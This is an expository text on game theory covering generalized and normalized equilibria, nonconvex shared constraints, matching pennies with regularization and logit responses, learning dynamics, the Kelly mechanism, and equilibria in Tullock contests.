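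Equal weights are not neutral either, because the equilibrium they select depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling player 1's payoff in the division game does not change the generalized equilibria, but equal weights then give player 1 two thirds of the resource. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only if the players' payoffs are in a common unit. Krawczyk assumes such a unit, for example dollars.

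Even then, the result may be implausible. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) describes cars on a road, where car 2 must not get ahead of car 3. In the solution with equal multipliers, car 3 does not block car 2, although one would expect it to.

Many real situations do supply the weights. *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) interprets equal multipliers as a uniform auction price and unequal ones as discriminatory prices. If polluters must all buy permits at one market price, which they take as given, their shadow prices are equal. Altman and colleagues link unequal weights to a scheme that shares a resource in proportion to bids but charges bidders at different rates.

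A regulator can also set the weights to serve a goal. In the river game, the outputs that maximise total profit within the limits are 24.63, 14.66 and 0.40. Krawczyk finds that weights of 1.001, 0.778 and 0.918 make them a normalized equilibrium, with shadow prices of about 0.543, 0.698 and 0.592. Total profit rises only from 81.94 to 82.21, so he expects a regulator to prefer equal treatment. These replies work where someone sets prices or assigns responsibility. Two people who reach for the same unit have no such institution, and the theory does not predict an equal split.

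### Feasible sets that are not convex

Rosen's theorems need a convex feasible set, but they need each player's payoff to be concave only in that player's own strategy. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, ask whether a similar player-by-player condition could be enough for constraints. Suppose two players choose x and y between 0 and 1 and must keep xy at or below 0.15. For fixed y, this is a linear limit on x. But the feasible set is not convex, because (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are feasible while their midpoint, (0.575, 0.575), has a product of about 0.33.

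They also require that, at boundary points where constraints hold with equality, each player can move in a direction that relaxes all of those constraints at once. The constraint (x − ½)(y − ½) ≥ 0 fails this condition at (½, ½), where neither player can change the product alone. As x rises past ½, player 2's feasible values switch from the lower half of the interval to the upper half, so best responses can jump.

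Jordan and Kamgarpour use a fixed-point theorem that goes back to Eilenberg and Montgomery in 1946 and Begle in 1950, because Kakutani's theorem requires a convex set. By this theorem, a continuous function from a set to itself has a fixed point if the set is compact, contractible and locally contractible. A set is contractible if all its points can slide continuously to a single point without leaving the set. It is locally contractible if the points near any given point can do the same without moving far from it.

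For two players who each choose one number, the proof takes a connected piece of the feasible set. For each x, the feasible values of y form an interval, so sliding each y to the middle of its interval flattens the piece onto a curve. All the points then slide along the curve to one point. The players best-respond in turn, because simultaneous responses could break the constraint. At (0.15, 0.15), for example, either player could move to 1, but not both. If payoffs are strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards by at least a fixed amount, a full round of responses is a continuous function, and neither player wants to move at its fixed point. For payoffs that are merely concave, the proof subtracts a small quadratic term and lets it shrink to zero.

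The players must also face the same constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example in which player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and each wants their own number to be as small as possible. Player 1 is bound only by y ≥ ½ and player 2 only by x ≥ ½. Whenever both constraints hold, either player can lower their number to zero without violating their own constraint, so there is no equilibrium.

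Jordan and Kamgarpour also state their theorem for vector strategies, but there it fails without a further assumption. Let each player choose a point in a disc of radius 1, and require the inner product x·y to be at least ½. This constraint is linear in each player's own point, and either player can relax it by moving in the direction of the other's point, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. Player 2 maximises x·y by choosing the point on the rim in the same direction as x. Player 1 maximises the inner product of x with y rotated by 30 degrees, so player 1 chooses the point on the rim 30 degrees ahead of player 2. Each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy and both responses are feasible, but they can't both hold at once, so no equilibrium exists. Without the constraint, it would be an equilibrium for both players to choose the centre of the disc. The constraint excludes the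 centre and leaves a feasible set with a hole, which is not contractible.

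## Matching pennies: payoffs that are concave but not strictly concave

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. A predictable player loses, so both have a reason to randomise. Each chooses the probability of showing heads, which is a continuous strategy like an output or a price. Each player's payoff is concave in their own probability but not strictly concave, and a player can have infinitely many best responses even though the game has only one equilibrium.

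### Straight-line payoffs

Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads and q the probability that player 2 does. The expected payoffs are

u₁ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and u₂ = −(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

For fixed q, player 1's payoff is a straight line in p with slope 2(2q − 1). Straight lines are concave, so a local best response is still a global one. If q = 0.6, the slope is 0.4 and the only best response is p = 1. If q is below ½, the only best response is p = 0. If q is exactly ½, the line is flat and every p is a best response.

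The equilibrium is still unique. If q were above ½, player 1 would choose p = 1, and player 2 would respond with q = 0. If q were below ½, player 1 would choose p = 0, and player 2 would respond with q = 1. So q must be ½ in equilibrium, and the same reasoning shows that p must be ½. At (½, ½) both players are indifferent, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

Rosen's theorem does not cover this game. If p changes by Δp and q by Δq, player 1's slope changes by 4Δq and player 2's by −4Δp. With equal weights the inner product is

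Δp·4Δq − Δq·4Δp = 0

for every pair of profiles. With unequal weights it is positive for some pairs. The game is therefore monotone but not diagonally strictly concave. Monotone games can have many equilibria, as the quadratic game with b = c = 1 does, so uniqueness needs a separate argument.

*Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022) shows that all two-person zero-sum games of this kind are monotone. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that if the players have finitely many pure strategies, the equilibria of such a game form a convex set, so there is either one equilibrium or infinitely many.

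### Gradient adjustment goes in circles

Suppose both players continuously follow the slopes of their own payoffs at equal speeds. Player 1 changes p at the rate 4(q − ½), and player 2 changes q at the rate −4(p − ½). The squared distance from the equilibrium, (p − ½)² + (q − ½)², then changes at the rate

8(p − ½)(q − ½) − 8(q − ½)(p − ½) = 0.

Players who start at (0.8, 0.5) pass through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), then return to their starting point and repeat the cycle. The distance stays the same because the inner product is zero, whereas under Rosen's condition the negative inner product made the distance shrink.

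*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) compares this motion to that of an ideal pendulum. The paths are more complicated in larger games, but *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that in zero-sum games with payoffs linear in each player's strategy, players who start at almost any point keep returning arbitrarily close to that point. This remains true in the paper's model when the payoffs vary periodically.

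Over a full circle, however, p and q both average ½ and each player's payoff averages 0, as in equilibrium. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves that when two players with two actions each follow their gradients, their average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies never converge.

If the players instead take discrete steps of size h, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16h², so their strategies spiral outwards until they reach the edge of the square.

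### Why no finite game satisfies Rosen's condition

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines expected payoffs for finite games, where each player has finitely many pure strategies. These payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. Diagonal strict concavity requires each payoff to be strictly concave in the player's own strategy, and a linear payoff is not strictly concave. So no finite game satisfies the condition in mixed strategies unless every player has only one pure strategy.

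*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) explains what this means for learning near an equilibrium where every player uses every pure strategy with positive probability. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian determine how gradient adjustment behaves near such an equilibrium, and linearity makes them sum to zero. If one has a negative real part, which draws the players in, another has a positive real part, which drives them away. Otherwise, all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, as in matching pennies, where they are ±4i.

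### The coordination game

Now suppose that both players receive (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes only the sign of player 2's payoff. The equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1), where each player gets 1, and (½, ½), where each gets 0. One of Nash's own examples has the same three equilibria, although each player gets −10 from a mismatch there.

The inner product with equal weights is now 8ΔpΔq, which is positive whenever both players move in the same direction. Gradient adjustment leads away from (½, ½) to one of the other equilibria, unless p + q = 1 at the start.

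### Adding curvature

In both games, subtract (e/2)(p − ½)² from player 1's payoff and (e/2)(q − ½)² from player 2's, where e is a positive number. Adding a term like this is called regularization. The slope of player 1's payoff becomes 4(q − ½) − e(p − ½), so the only best response is

p = ½ + 4(q − ½)/e,

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this lies outside the interval. For example, with e = 1 and q = 0.6, player 1 chooses p = 0.9.

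In matching pennies, the interaction terms still cancel and the inner product is −e(Δp² + Δq²), so Rosen's condition holds for every positive e. The equilibrium is still (½, ½), but gradient adjustment now spirals into it. The distance to the equilibrium falls by about 79 per cent on each turn of the spiral if e = 1, and by about 15 per cent if e = 0.1.

In the coordination game, the inner product is 8ΔpΔq − e(Δp² + Δq²). When Δp = Δq, this is negative only if e is above 4. No choice of weights lowers this threshold, because dividing the payoffs by e gives the quadratic game with b = c = 4/e, for which Rosen's condition holds only if bc < 1. For e below 4, each player has a unique best response to every strategy of the other, yet all three equilibria remain. For e above 4, the added term removes the two equilibria that the players would have preferred and leaves only (½, ½), where both get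 0.

The added term can also move an equilibrium. The equilibrium of matching pennies stays in place only because the term is centred on ½. If player 1's term were (e/2)(p − 0.8)² instead, the equilibrium would be at about (0.52, 0.43) for e = 1 and (0.50, 0.49) for e = 0.1.

### Why would an indifferent player mix?

An old objection to mixed equilibria is that the players have no reason to play them. If player 2 chooses q = ½, player 1 gets 0 from p = ½, from p = 0.9 and from always showing heads. But if player 1 chose any p other than ½, player 2 would no longer want to choose q = ½.

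John Harsanyi replied in 1973 that players are never quite certain of one another's payoffs. Suppose that player 1 gets a small bonus s for showing heads, which may be negative and which only player 1 knows. To player 2, every value between −k and k is equally likely. Apart from the bonus, heads earns player 1 an average of 4(q − ½) more than tails. Player 1 therefore shows heads if s is above −4(q − ½) and tails if it is below, and is indifferent at only one value of s, which has probability zero. As player 2 sees it, the probability of heads is

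p = ½ + 2(q − ½)/k,

again limited to between 0 and 1. This is exactly the best response under added curvature with e = 2k. With k = ½ and q = 0.6, player 1 shows heads unless s is below −0.4, which happens one time in ten, so p = 0.9.

If player 2 has a private bonus of the same kind, drawn independently, the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads when their own bonus is positive. Neither player randomises, but each expects the other to show heads with probability one half. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria like this one as the private variations shrink to zero. Game theorists call this purification. The variations must be private because if player 2 could see player 1's bonus, player 2 would know which side player 1 was going to show, and player 1 would have to randomise again.

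Purification answers the objection about indifference, but it doesn't show that players would reach a mixed equilibrium. The equilibrium at (½, ½) in the coordination game can be purified too, but if k is below 2 and q rises slightly above ½, p rises by more, which raises q further, and the players move away from the equilibrium. This is why So and Ma don't try to defend every mixed equilibrium. They find that if players can robustly learn a mixed equilibrium, no small joint change in strategies would benefit everyone, ignoring the parts of each player's payoff that the player can't influence. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails this test, since both players would gain by moving together towards heads.

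*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines Harsanyi's idea with the older view that people mix to conceal their plans. Each player privately assigns some probability to the opponent finding out their mixed strategy. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew p could limit player 1's expected payoff to −|2p − 1|. If the opponent plays q = ½ when they don't find out p, even a small chance of discovery makes p = ½ strictly better for player 1 than any other choice.

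### Logit responses

Another common way to add curvature uses entropy, a measure of how random a choice is. For a choice between two sides it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = ½ and zero when the choice is certain. If player 1 maximises (2p − 1)(2q − 1) + τH(p) for some positive τ, the unique best response is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2(2q − 1)/τ)).

This is the logit response. With more than two pure strategies, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by τ. The second derivative of τH(p) is −τ/(p(1 − p)), which is at most −4τ, so the player's objective is strictly concave. With τ = 1 and q = 0.6, player 1 chooses p ≈ 0.60. Unlike the quadratic term, entropy has an infinite slope at 0 and 1, so the player always plays both sides with positive probability.

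McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, treat such responses as choices made with random error. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's probabilities are a noisy response to the others' actual probabilities. Harsanyi's bonuses lead to the same formula if s follows a logistic distribution with scale τ. As the error in the logit version goes to zero, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and in almost all games this process selects one of them.

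McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from several experiments. But in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show that the general concept can fit any behaviour in any finite game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. A good fit is therefore informative only under further assumptions, such as a specific formula for the errors.

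The difference between the two games carries over to logit responses. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that a finite two-player zero-sum game with entropy terms has a unique solution for every positive τ. The coordination game has a unique logit equilibrium only if τ is at least 1. At τ = 0.5 it has three, in which both players show heads with probability of about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, respectively.

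### Learning with added curvature

Recent work on learning uses these terms to make the players' current strategies converge, not only their averages. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) study finite zero-sum games in which players don't know the payoff table and see only their own result in each round. They add a penalty of weight τ for departing from a reference strategy, which amounts to an entropy term if the reference is uniform. This penalty makes the game strongly monotone (the inner product is at most a negative constant times the squared distance between the profiles) and gives it a unique equilibrium.

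A larger τ speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from the original one. After T rounds, the players' distance from the new equilibrium is of order 1/(τ√T), while the error from using the new equilibrium in the original game is of order τ. Balancing the two gives a τ of order T^(−1/4). With this τ, the total the players could gain by deviating shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

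Fiegel and colleagues also prove that no method can do better if the players cannot observe each other's actions and their current strategies must converge. Averages can converge at the rate T^(−1/2). Cutting the remaining gain to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds for averages and about 10,000 times as many for current strategies. Current strategies converge more slowly because, as one player approaches the equilibrium mix, the other player's actions earn increasingly similar payoffs, so that player learns less from each round about which action is better. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) studies the same problem with a logarithmic term in place of entropy.

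So and Ma let players move a fixed fraction of the way towards their smoothed best responses in each round. Near a mixed equilibrium of the stable type, this process converges for any amount of smoothing if the fraction is small enough, but less smoothing requires a smaller fraction. With the quadratic term in matching pennies, the fraction must be below 2e²/(e² + 16), which is about 12 per cent for e = 1 and 0.12 per cent for e = 0.1.

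Outside zero-sum games, the curvature usually has to outweigh the interaction between players, as in the coordination game. *DICE* (2026), which applies entropy terms to groups of language models, proves uniqueness when the smallest entropy weight exceeds a measure of this interaction. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) likewise strengthens its added terms until a modified game is strongly monotone. The players then learn the modified game's equilibrium, which may be far from any equilibrium of the original.

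In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report that no known learning rule both converges to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game and is practical to compute at each step. They conjecture that no such rule exists unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute.

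## Contests for a prize: when spending more pays more than in proportion

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, however large or small the stakes. In a contest for a prize, whether there is one depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980 to describe people who spend money to obtain political favours. Two players spend x and y, neither gets the money back, and player 1 wins a prize worth V with probability

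p = xᴿ/(xᴿ + yᴿ).

Player 2 wins otherwise, and if neither spends anything, each wins with probability ½. The players' payoffs are Vp − x and V(1 − p) − y. The number R measures how decisive spending is, because a player who doubles their spending multiplies their odds, p/(1 − p), by 2ᴿ. Each player's payoff is concave in their own spending if R is at most 1, but not if R is larger. A pure equilibrium still exists as long as R is at most 2.

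### One ticket for each unit of money

At R = 1 the contest is a lottery in which each unit of money buys one ticket. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, apply this model to Bitcoin miners, whose chance of earning the next reward is proportional to their computing power.

The slope of player 1's payoff is Vy/(x + y)² − 1, and the second derivative is −2Vy/(x + y)³, which is negative whenever player 2 spends anything. Player 1 then has a unique best response, which is √(Vy) − y, or zero if y is at least V. If both players' slopes are zero, then Vy = (x + y)² = Vx, so each spends V/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25 and expects to gain 25.

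There is no equilibrium in which only one player spends, because that player could spend half as much and still be certain to win. If neither spends, either player could gain almost V/2 by spending a tiny sum. Payoffs are discontinuous there, so the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem does not apply, and we have to use the calculation itself to show that an equilibrium exists. There are no mixed equilibria either, because a rival in equilibrium must spend something with positive probability, which makes a player's expected payoff strictly concave.

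With n identical players, each spends (n − 1)V/n². Ten players competing for a prize of 100 spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

### The Kelly mechanism

The same formula can divide a resource instead of awarding a prize. In the Kelly mechanism, a network operator shares out bandwidth in proportion to bids, and all users pay what they bid. User i bids bᵢ, receives the share βᵢ = bᵢ/T, where T is the total of all bids, and has the payoff Uᵢ(βᵢ) − bᵢ. If Uᵢ(βᵢ) = Vβᵢ, this is the lottery with a guaranteed share instead of a chance of winning the prize.

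For anyone who bids a positive amount, the first-order condition is

Uᵢ′(βᵢ)(1 − βᵢ) = T.

The factor 1 − βᵢ appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the bandwidth the user was already getting. Large users therefore limit their bids, and some bandwidth goes to users who value it less. Suppose one user values the whole capacity at 100 and very many small users value it at 50 each. A small user's share is close to zero, so T is 50, and the large user's condition, 100(1 − β) = 50, gives a share of one half. The total value is 50 + 25 = 75, while giving everything to the large user would yield 100. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) cites a theorem of Johari and Tsitsiklis that an equilibrium always achieves at least three quarters of the best possible total.

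### Where Rosen's test fails

Altman and colleagues tried to prove uniqueness for the Kelly mechanism with Rosen's matrix test. With two users who each value a share at its size, the matrix G + Gᵀ is 1/(b₁ + b₂)³ times

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | −4r₁b₂ | (r₁ − r₂)(b₁ − b₂) |
| b₂ | (r₁ − r₂)(b₁ − b₂) | −4r₂b₁ |

If user 2 bids zero, the top left entry is zero, so the matrix is not negative definite for any weights. Altman and colleagues could not settle whether Rosen's condition itself also fails, but it does. User 1 then gets the whole resource for any positive bid, so its payoff is 1 − b₁. This is a straight line, which rules out the condition as it did in matching pennies.

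However, the failure is confined to the boundary. With equal weights the off-diagonal entries vanish, and the matrix is negative definite whenever both bids are positive. The same holds for any number of users with this valuation. If the bids change in the direction v, let S be the sum of the changes and m the sum of the products βᵢvᵢ. Then

v·Gv = −[(S − m)² + Σᵢ vᵢ² − m²]/T².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m² is at most Σᵢ βᵢ² times Σᵢ vᵢ². The shares βᵢ add up to 1, so if at least two users bid, Σᵢ βᵢ² is below 1 and v·Gv is negative for every non-zero v. If the users place different values Vᵢ on each unit of the resource, weights of 1/Vᵢ give the same matrix.

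Rosen's argument therefore still works here if we restrict it to profiles with at least two positive bids. These profiles form a convex set, Rosen's inequality holds between any two of them, and no other profile can be an equilibrium.

### Generalized diagonal strict concavity

For users with other concave valuations, Altman and colleagues changed the condition instead. Let mᵢ now stand for the slope of user i's payoff in their own bid, and mark a second profile with primes. Their generalized condition requires, for any two profiles with different shares,

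Σᵢ rᵢ(β′ᵢ − βᵢ)(T′m′ᵢ − Tmᵢ) < 0.

This version replaces the bids in Rosen's version with shares and multiplies the slopes by total bids. In the general definition, T can be any nonnegative function of the profile that is not zero at an equilibrium. Setting T = 1 everywhere gives Rosen's condition.

In the Kelly mechanism, Tmᵢ equals Uᵢ′(βᵢ)(1 − βᵢ) − T. With equal weights, the last term contributes −(T′ − T)Σᵢ(β′ᵢ − βᵢ), which is zero because the shares add up to 1 in both profiles. The rest is negative, because Uᵢ′(βᵢ)(1 − βᵢ) falls as βᵢ rises. Any two equilibria therefore have the same shares, by the same steps as in Rosen's proof. The first-order condition of any user who bids then determines T, and T and the shares determine all the bids.

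Altman and colleagues use Rosen's theorem to show that an equilibrium exists, but the theorem requires continuous payoffs, and these payoffs jump when all bids are zero. Existence follows instead from another result in their paper, that the equilibrium shares are those of a normalized equilibrium in a game where users divide the resource directly. In that game, user i's payoff has slope Uᵢ′(a)(1 − a) at share a. Its payoffs are continuous, so Rosen's theorem applies, and its shadow price λ equals the sum of the bids. If each user values a share at its size, the slope is 1 − a, and this is the earlier game in which two players divide one unit and each would like all of it.

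If the operator charges users at different rates, so that user i pays bᵢ/rᵢ for a bid of bᵢ, the shares equal those in the normalized equilibrium with weights rᵢ.

### When the prize depends on total spending

Other contests have a unique equilibrium even though Rosen's condition fails well inside the set of profiles. *Concave Pro-rata Games* (Johnson, Diamandis and colleagues, 2022) studies players who put money into a pool. The pool pays out f(T), a concave function of the total T with f(0) = 0, and a player who contributed x receives the fraction x/T of the payout. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) groups these games with Tullock contests whose prize depends on total spending, a line of work Chung began in 1996.

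The main application is a currency exchange that combines all orders into a single trade and splits the proceeds, so that nobody can profit from the order in which trades are processed. Cournot competition with constant unit costs also has this form, since each firm's share of the industry's profit equals its share of total output.

Suppose that f is strictly concave and positive up to some total, where it returns to zero. The slope of a player's payoff is

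(1 − β)f(T)/T + βf′(T),

where β is that player's share of the pool. In equilibrium f(T) is positive and every player's slope is zero, so f′(T) must be negative. For a given T, the expression therefore falls as β rises, and only one value of β makes it zero. All n players must contribute the same amount. The total is then the one that maximises Tⁿ⁻¹f(T), and there is only one such total.

With two players and f(T) = T − T¹⁰, a player who contributes x gets x(1 − T⁹), and in the only equilibrium each contributes about 0.41. Consider the profiles (0.95, 0) and (0.93, 0.04). Player 1 contributes 0.02 less in the second, but the slope of player 1's payoff falls by 1.02, because the pool is close to the level at which payoffs are zero and even a small addition by player 2 sharply reduces player 1's payoff. Player 2 contributes 0.04 more, with a slope that is lower by 0.41. The inner product in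 Rosen's condition is therefore about 0.0204r₁ − 0.0165r₂, which is positive whenever r₁ is more than about 0.81 times r₂, including when the weights are equal. For smaller r₁, exchanging the players in both profiles gives a positive inner product. So no weights satisfy the condition.

Johnson and colleagues also state that Rosen's condition fails for these games, but their strictly concave example satisfies it with equal weights. The example uses f(T) = 8nT − T², which makes the game Cournot competition with linear demand. They write the inequality with the sign that applies to costs, but payoffs require the opposite sign.

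The equilibrium gets worse for the players as their number grows. With f(T) = T − T¹⁰, the pool's largest possible total payout is 0.70. In equilibrium, the total payout is 0.68 with two players, 0.44 with ten and 0.08 with a hundred.

### Increasing returns to spending

Return to a fixed prize, and let R exceed 1. The slope of player 1's winning probability in x is Rp(1 − p)/x, and its second derivative is

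Rp(1 − p)[R(1 − 2p) − 1]/x².

The cost of spending is linear, so the payoff is convex wherever this is positive, which is where

p < (1 − 1/R)/2.

A player who is far behind therefore gains more from each unit of money than from the one before. This holds while the player's chance of winning is below 1/6 if R = 1.5, and below 1/3 if R = 3. It never holds if R is at most 1.

We can also treat xᴿ as the number of lottery tickets a player gets by spending x, so that z tickets cost z^(1/R). If R is below 1, each further ticket costs more than the last, so costs are convex. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, notes that contests with convex costs always have a unique pure equilibrium. If R is above 1, each further ticket costs less than the last, and a player may do better to buy many tickets or none than to buy a few.

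The first-order conditions still have only one solution. For player 1 the condition is x = VRp(1 − p). Player 2's condition has the same right-hand side, so x = y and p = ½, and both players spend

x = y = RV/4.

The second derivative of each payoff there is −4/(RV), so this profile is a strict local maximum for each player at every R. Each player wins half the time and has an expected payoff of

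V/2 − RV/4 = V(2 − R)/4.

Beyond R = 2 this is negative, and a player would do better to spend nothing.

### A local equilibrium in which both players lose

With R = 1.5 and V = 100, each player spends 37.5 and expects to gain 12.5. Against a rival who spends 37.5, a player who spends 3 has a 2.2 per cent chance of winning and loses 0.79 on average. A player who spends 10 gains 2.1 on average, and one who spends 20 gains 8.0. As spending increases from zero, the expected payoff falls below zero, rises to 12.5 and then falls again, so it is not even quasi-concave. But no other level of spending pays more than 12.5, so (37.5, 37.5) is still a Nash equilibrium.

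With R = 3, each player spends 75 at the first-order point. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so each loses 25 on average. If one player spends 75, the other's payoffs from spending different amounts are as follows.

| Own spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 1.9% | −18.1 |
| 46 | 18.7% | −27.3 |
| 70 | 44.8% | −25.2 |
| 75 | 50% | −25 |
| 80 | 54.8% | −25.2 |
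| 100 | 70.3% | −29.7 |

Spending 70 or 80 is slightly worse than spending 75. No small change helps a player, who would have to cut spending below about 33 to lose less than 25. A player who spends nothing, however, loses nothing, so the profile is a local Nash equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The case resembles that of the two firms that each lose 4 because of a fixed cost and would do better to close, although here the payoffs are smooth wherever both players spend.

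Gradient adjustment leads to this outcome if the players start out equal. When both spend x, the slope of each player's payoff with respect to their own spending is 75/x − 1, which is positive for any x below 75. If both begin at 1, where each expects a profit of 49, they raise their spending together until they reach 75, where each expects to lose 25. Throughout, each player gains from their own increase and loses from the other's.

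A short calculation explains why no pure equilibrium exists beyond R = 2. When a player's spending satisfies the first-order condition, the payoff is Vp − VRp(1 − p), which is at least zero only if

p ≥ 1 − 1/R.

Competing is worthwhile only if a player's chance of winning is high enough. At R = 3 it must be at least two thirds, and two players cannot both have that chance. If one withdraws, the other cuts spending to almost nothing, and the first then wants to return.

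| R | Payoff is convex where the chance of winning is below | Spending of each player at the first-order point, V = 100 | Payoff there | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1/6 | 37.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/3 | 75 | −25 | No |

### Combining several small contests

A contest made up of several smaller contests can be too decisive even if none of the smaller ones is. Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, study two players who compete on several battlefields at once, as parties do in electoral districts. Each battlefield is a Tullock contest with R at most 1, and the number of battlefields each player wins determines how they divide the prize.

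Suppose that each battlefield is a lottery, both players have the same costs, and the player who wins more battlefields takes the whole prize, with ties split equally. With six battlefields, the first-order conditions give spending of 15/32 of the prize per player, which is less than the half that each expects to win. With seven, they give 35/64, which is more than half, so each player would do better to withdraw. The majority rule turns a small advantage on every battlefield into a larger advantage overall. When the players spend nearly equal amounts, it works like a single contest with R = 1.875 for six battlefields and about 2.19 for seven.

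### Three or more players

With n players, the condition that each competitor must win with probability of at least 1 − 1/R becomes much stricter. The probabilities add up to 1, so all n can compete only if n(1 − 1/R) ≤ 1, or

R ≤ n/(n − 1).

The threshold is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. At the symmetric first-order point, each player spends RV(n − 1)/n² and has an expected payoff of V(n − R(n − 1))/n², which is negative beyond the threshold. The point can still be a local Nash equilibrium there. With three players, it remains one until R reaches 3. Above 3, each player's payoff is convex at a one-third chance of winning, so each player's spending is at a local minimum of their payoff.

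Beyond the threshold there may still be pure equilibria in which some players stay out. Suppose there are four players, with R = 1.5 and V = 100. If all four compete, each spends about 28 and loses about 3 on average. If three compete, each spends 33.3 and breaks even on average, and the fourth would lose money by joining. If only two compete, each spends 37.5 and gains 12.5 on average. A third would lose money on average by spending any amount, and would lose at least 3.5 by spending 10 or more.

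Spending less would reduce the loss, but no positive amount would break even. The competitors can be any two or any three of the four players, so this game has ten pure equilibria, whereas the same contest between two players has one.

### Mixed equilibria beyond R = 2

When R is above 2, two players have to randomise. According to Ewerhart's *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (2014), Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved in 1994 that there is a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which the players' expected spending adds up to the whole prize, so each has an expected payoff of zero. They approximated it by computing equilibria of contests with finitely many spending levels, which left its exact form unclear.

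Ewerhart shows that each player mixes over infinitely many separate amounts, which shrink towards zero. With R = 3 and V = 100, a player spends about 60.1 with probability 0.79, 14.4 with probability 0.14, 4.7 with probability 0.04, and smaller sums the rest of the time. In about 63 per cent of contests both players spend 60.1, so together they spend more than the prize is worth. Amounts in between do worse. For example, spending 30 loses about 2 on average, because it rarely beats 60.1 and is more than a player needs to spend against 14.4.

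To see why there is no smallest amount, suppose there were one, m. It cannot be zero, because a player who spent a tiny sum instead would win for certain whenever the rival spent zero. A player who spends m wins with a probability p of at most ½ against every amount the rival might choose. The first-order condition implies that m equals VR times the expected value of p(1 − p). Since 1 − p is at least ½, expected winnings are at most 2m/R, which is less than m if R is above 2. The player would therefore lose money by spending m and would prefer to spend nothing.

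The amounts are separate because the expected payoff is an analytic function of positive spending, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. All amounts in the mixture must give the same expected payoff. If infinitely many of them lay arbitrarily close to some positive amount, the payoff would be constant for all positive spending, but it falls without limit as spending rises.

Ewerhart (2024) proves in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies. As Kuang and Lu explain for their own game, adding the rival's spending to each player's payoff leaves best responses unchanged, because no player controls the rival's spending. With two players, the new payoffs sum to V, so the contest has the same equilibria as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This helps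 with questions of uniqueness, because in such a game one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

This implies that the equilibrium is unique when R is below 2. Each player has a unique best response at the pure equilibrium, and the strategies in any other equilibrium would also have to be best responses to those in the first, so the two equilibria must be the same. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) also rules out any other coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker form of correlated equilibrium in which players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear their recommendation.

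With more than two players and R above 2, two of them can play a mixed equilibrium while the rest stay out. Ewerhart describes such equilibria for players who value the prize differently. If the two highest values are 100 and 80, the player with the higher value always mixes as if both valued the prize at 80. The player with the lower value does the same four times in five and otherwise stays out.

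### Learning and computation

Even at R = 1, players may fail to reach the equilibrium by best responses. But if two players both value the prize at 100 and take turns, starting from a spending of 1, they choose 9, 21, about 24.83 and about 24.9997. They converge this fast because the best-response curve is flat at the equilibrium, so a small error by one player causes a far smaller error in the other's reply. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that larger groups of identical players also converge quickly if the next player to move is chosen at random.

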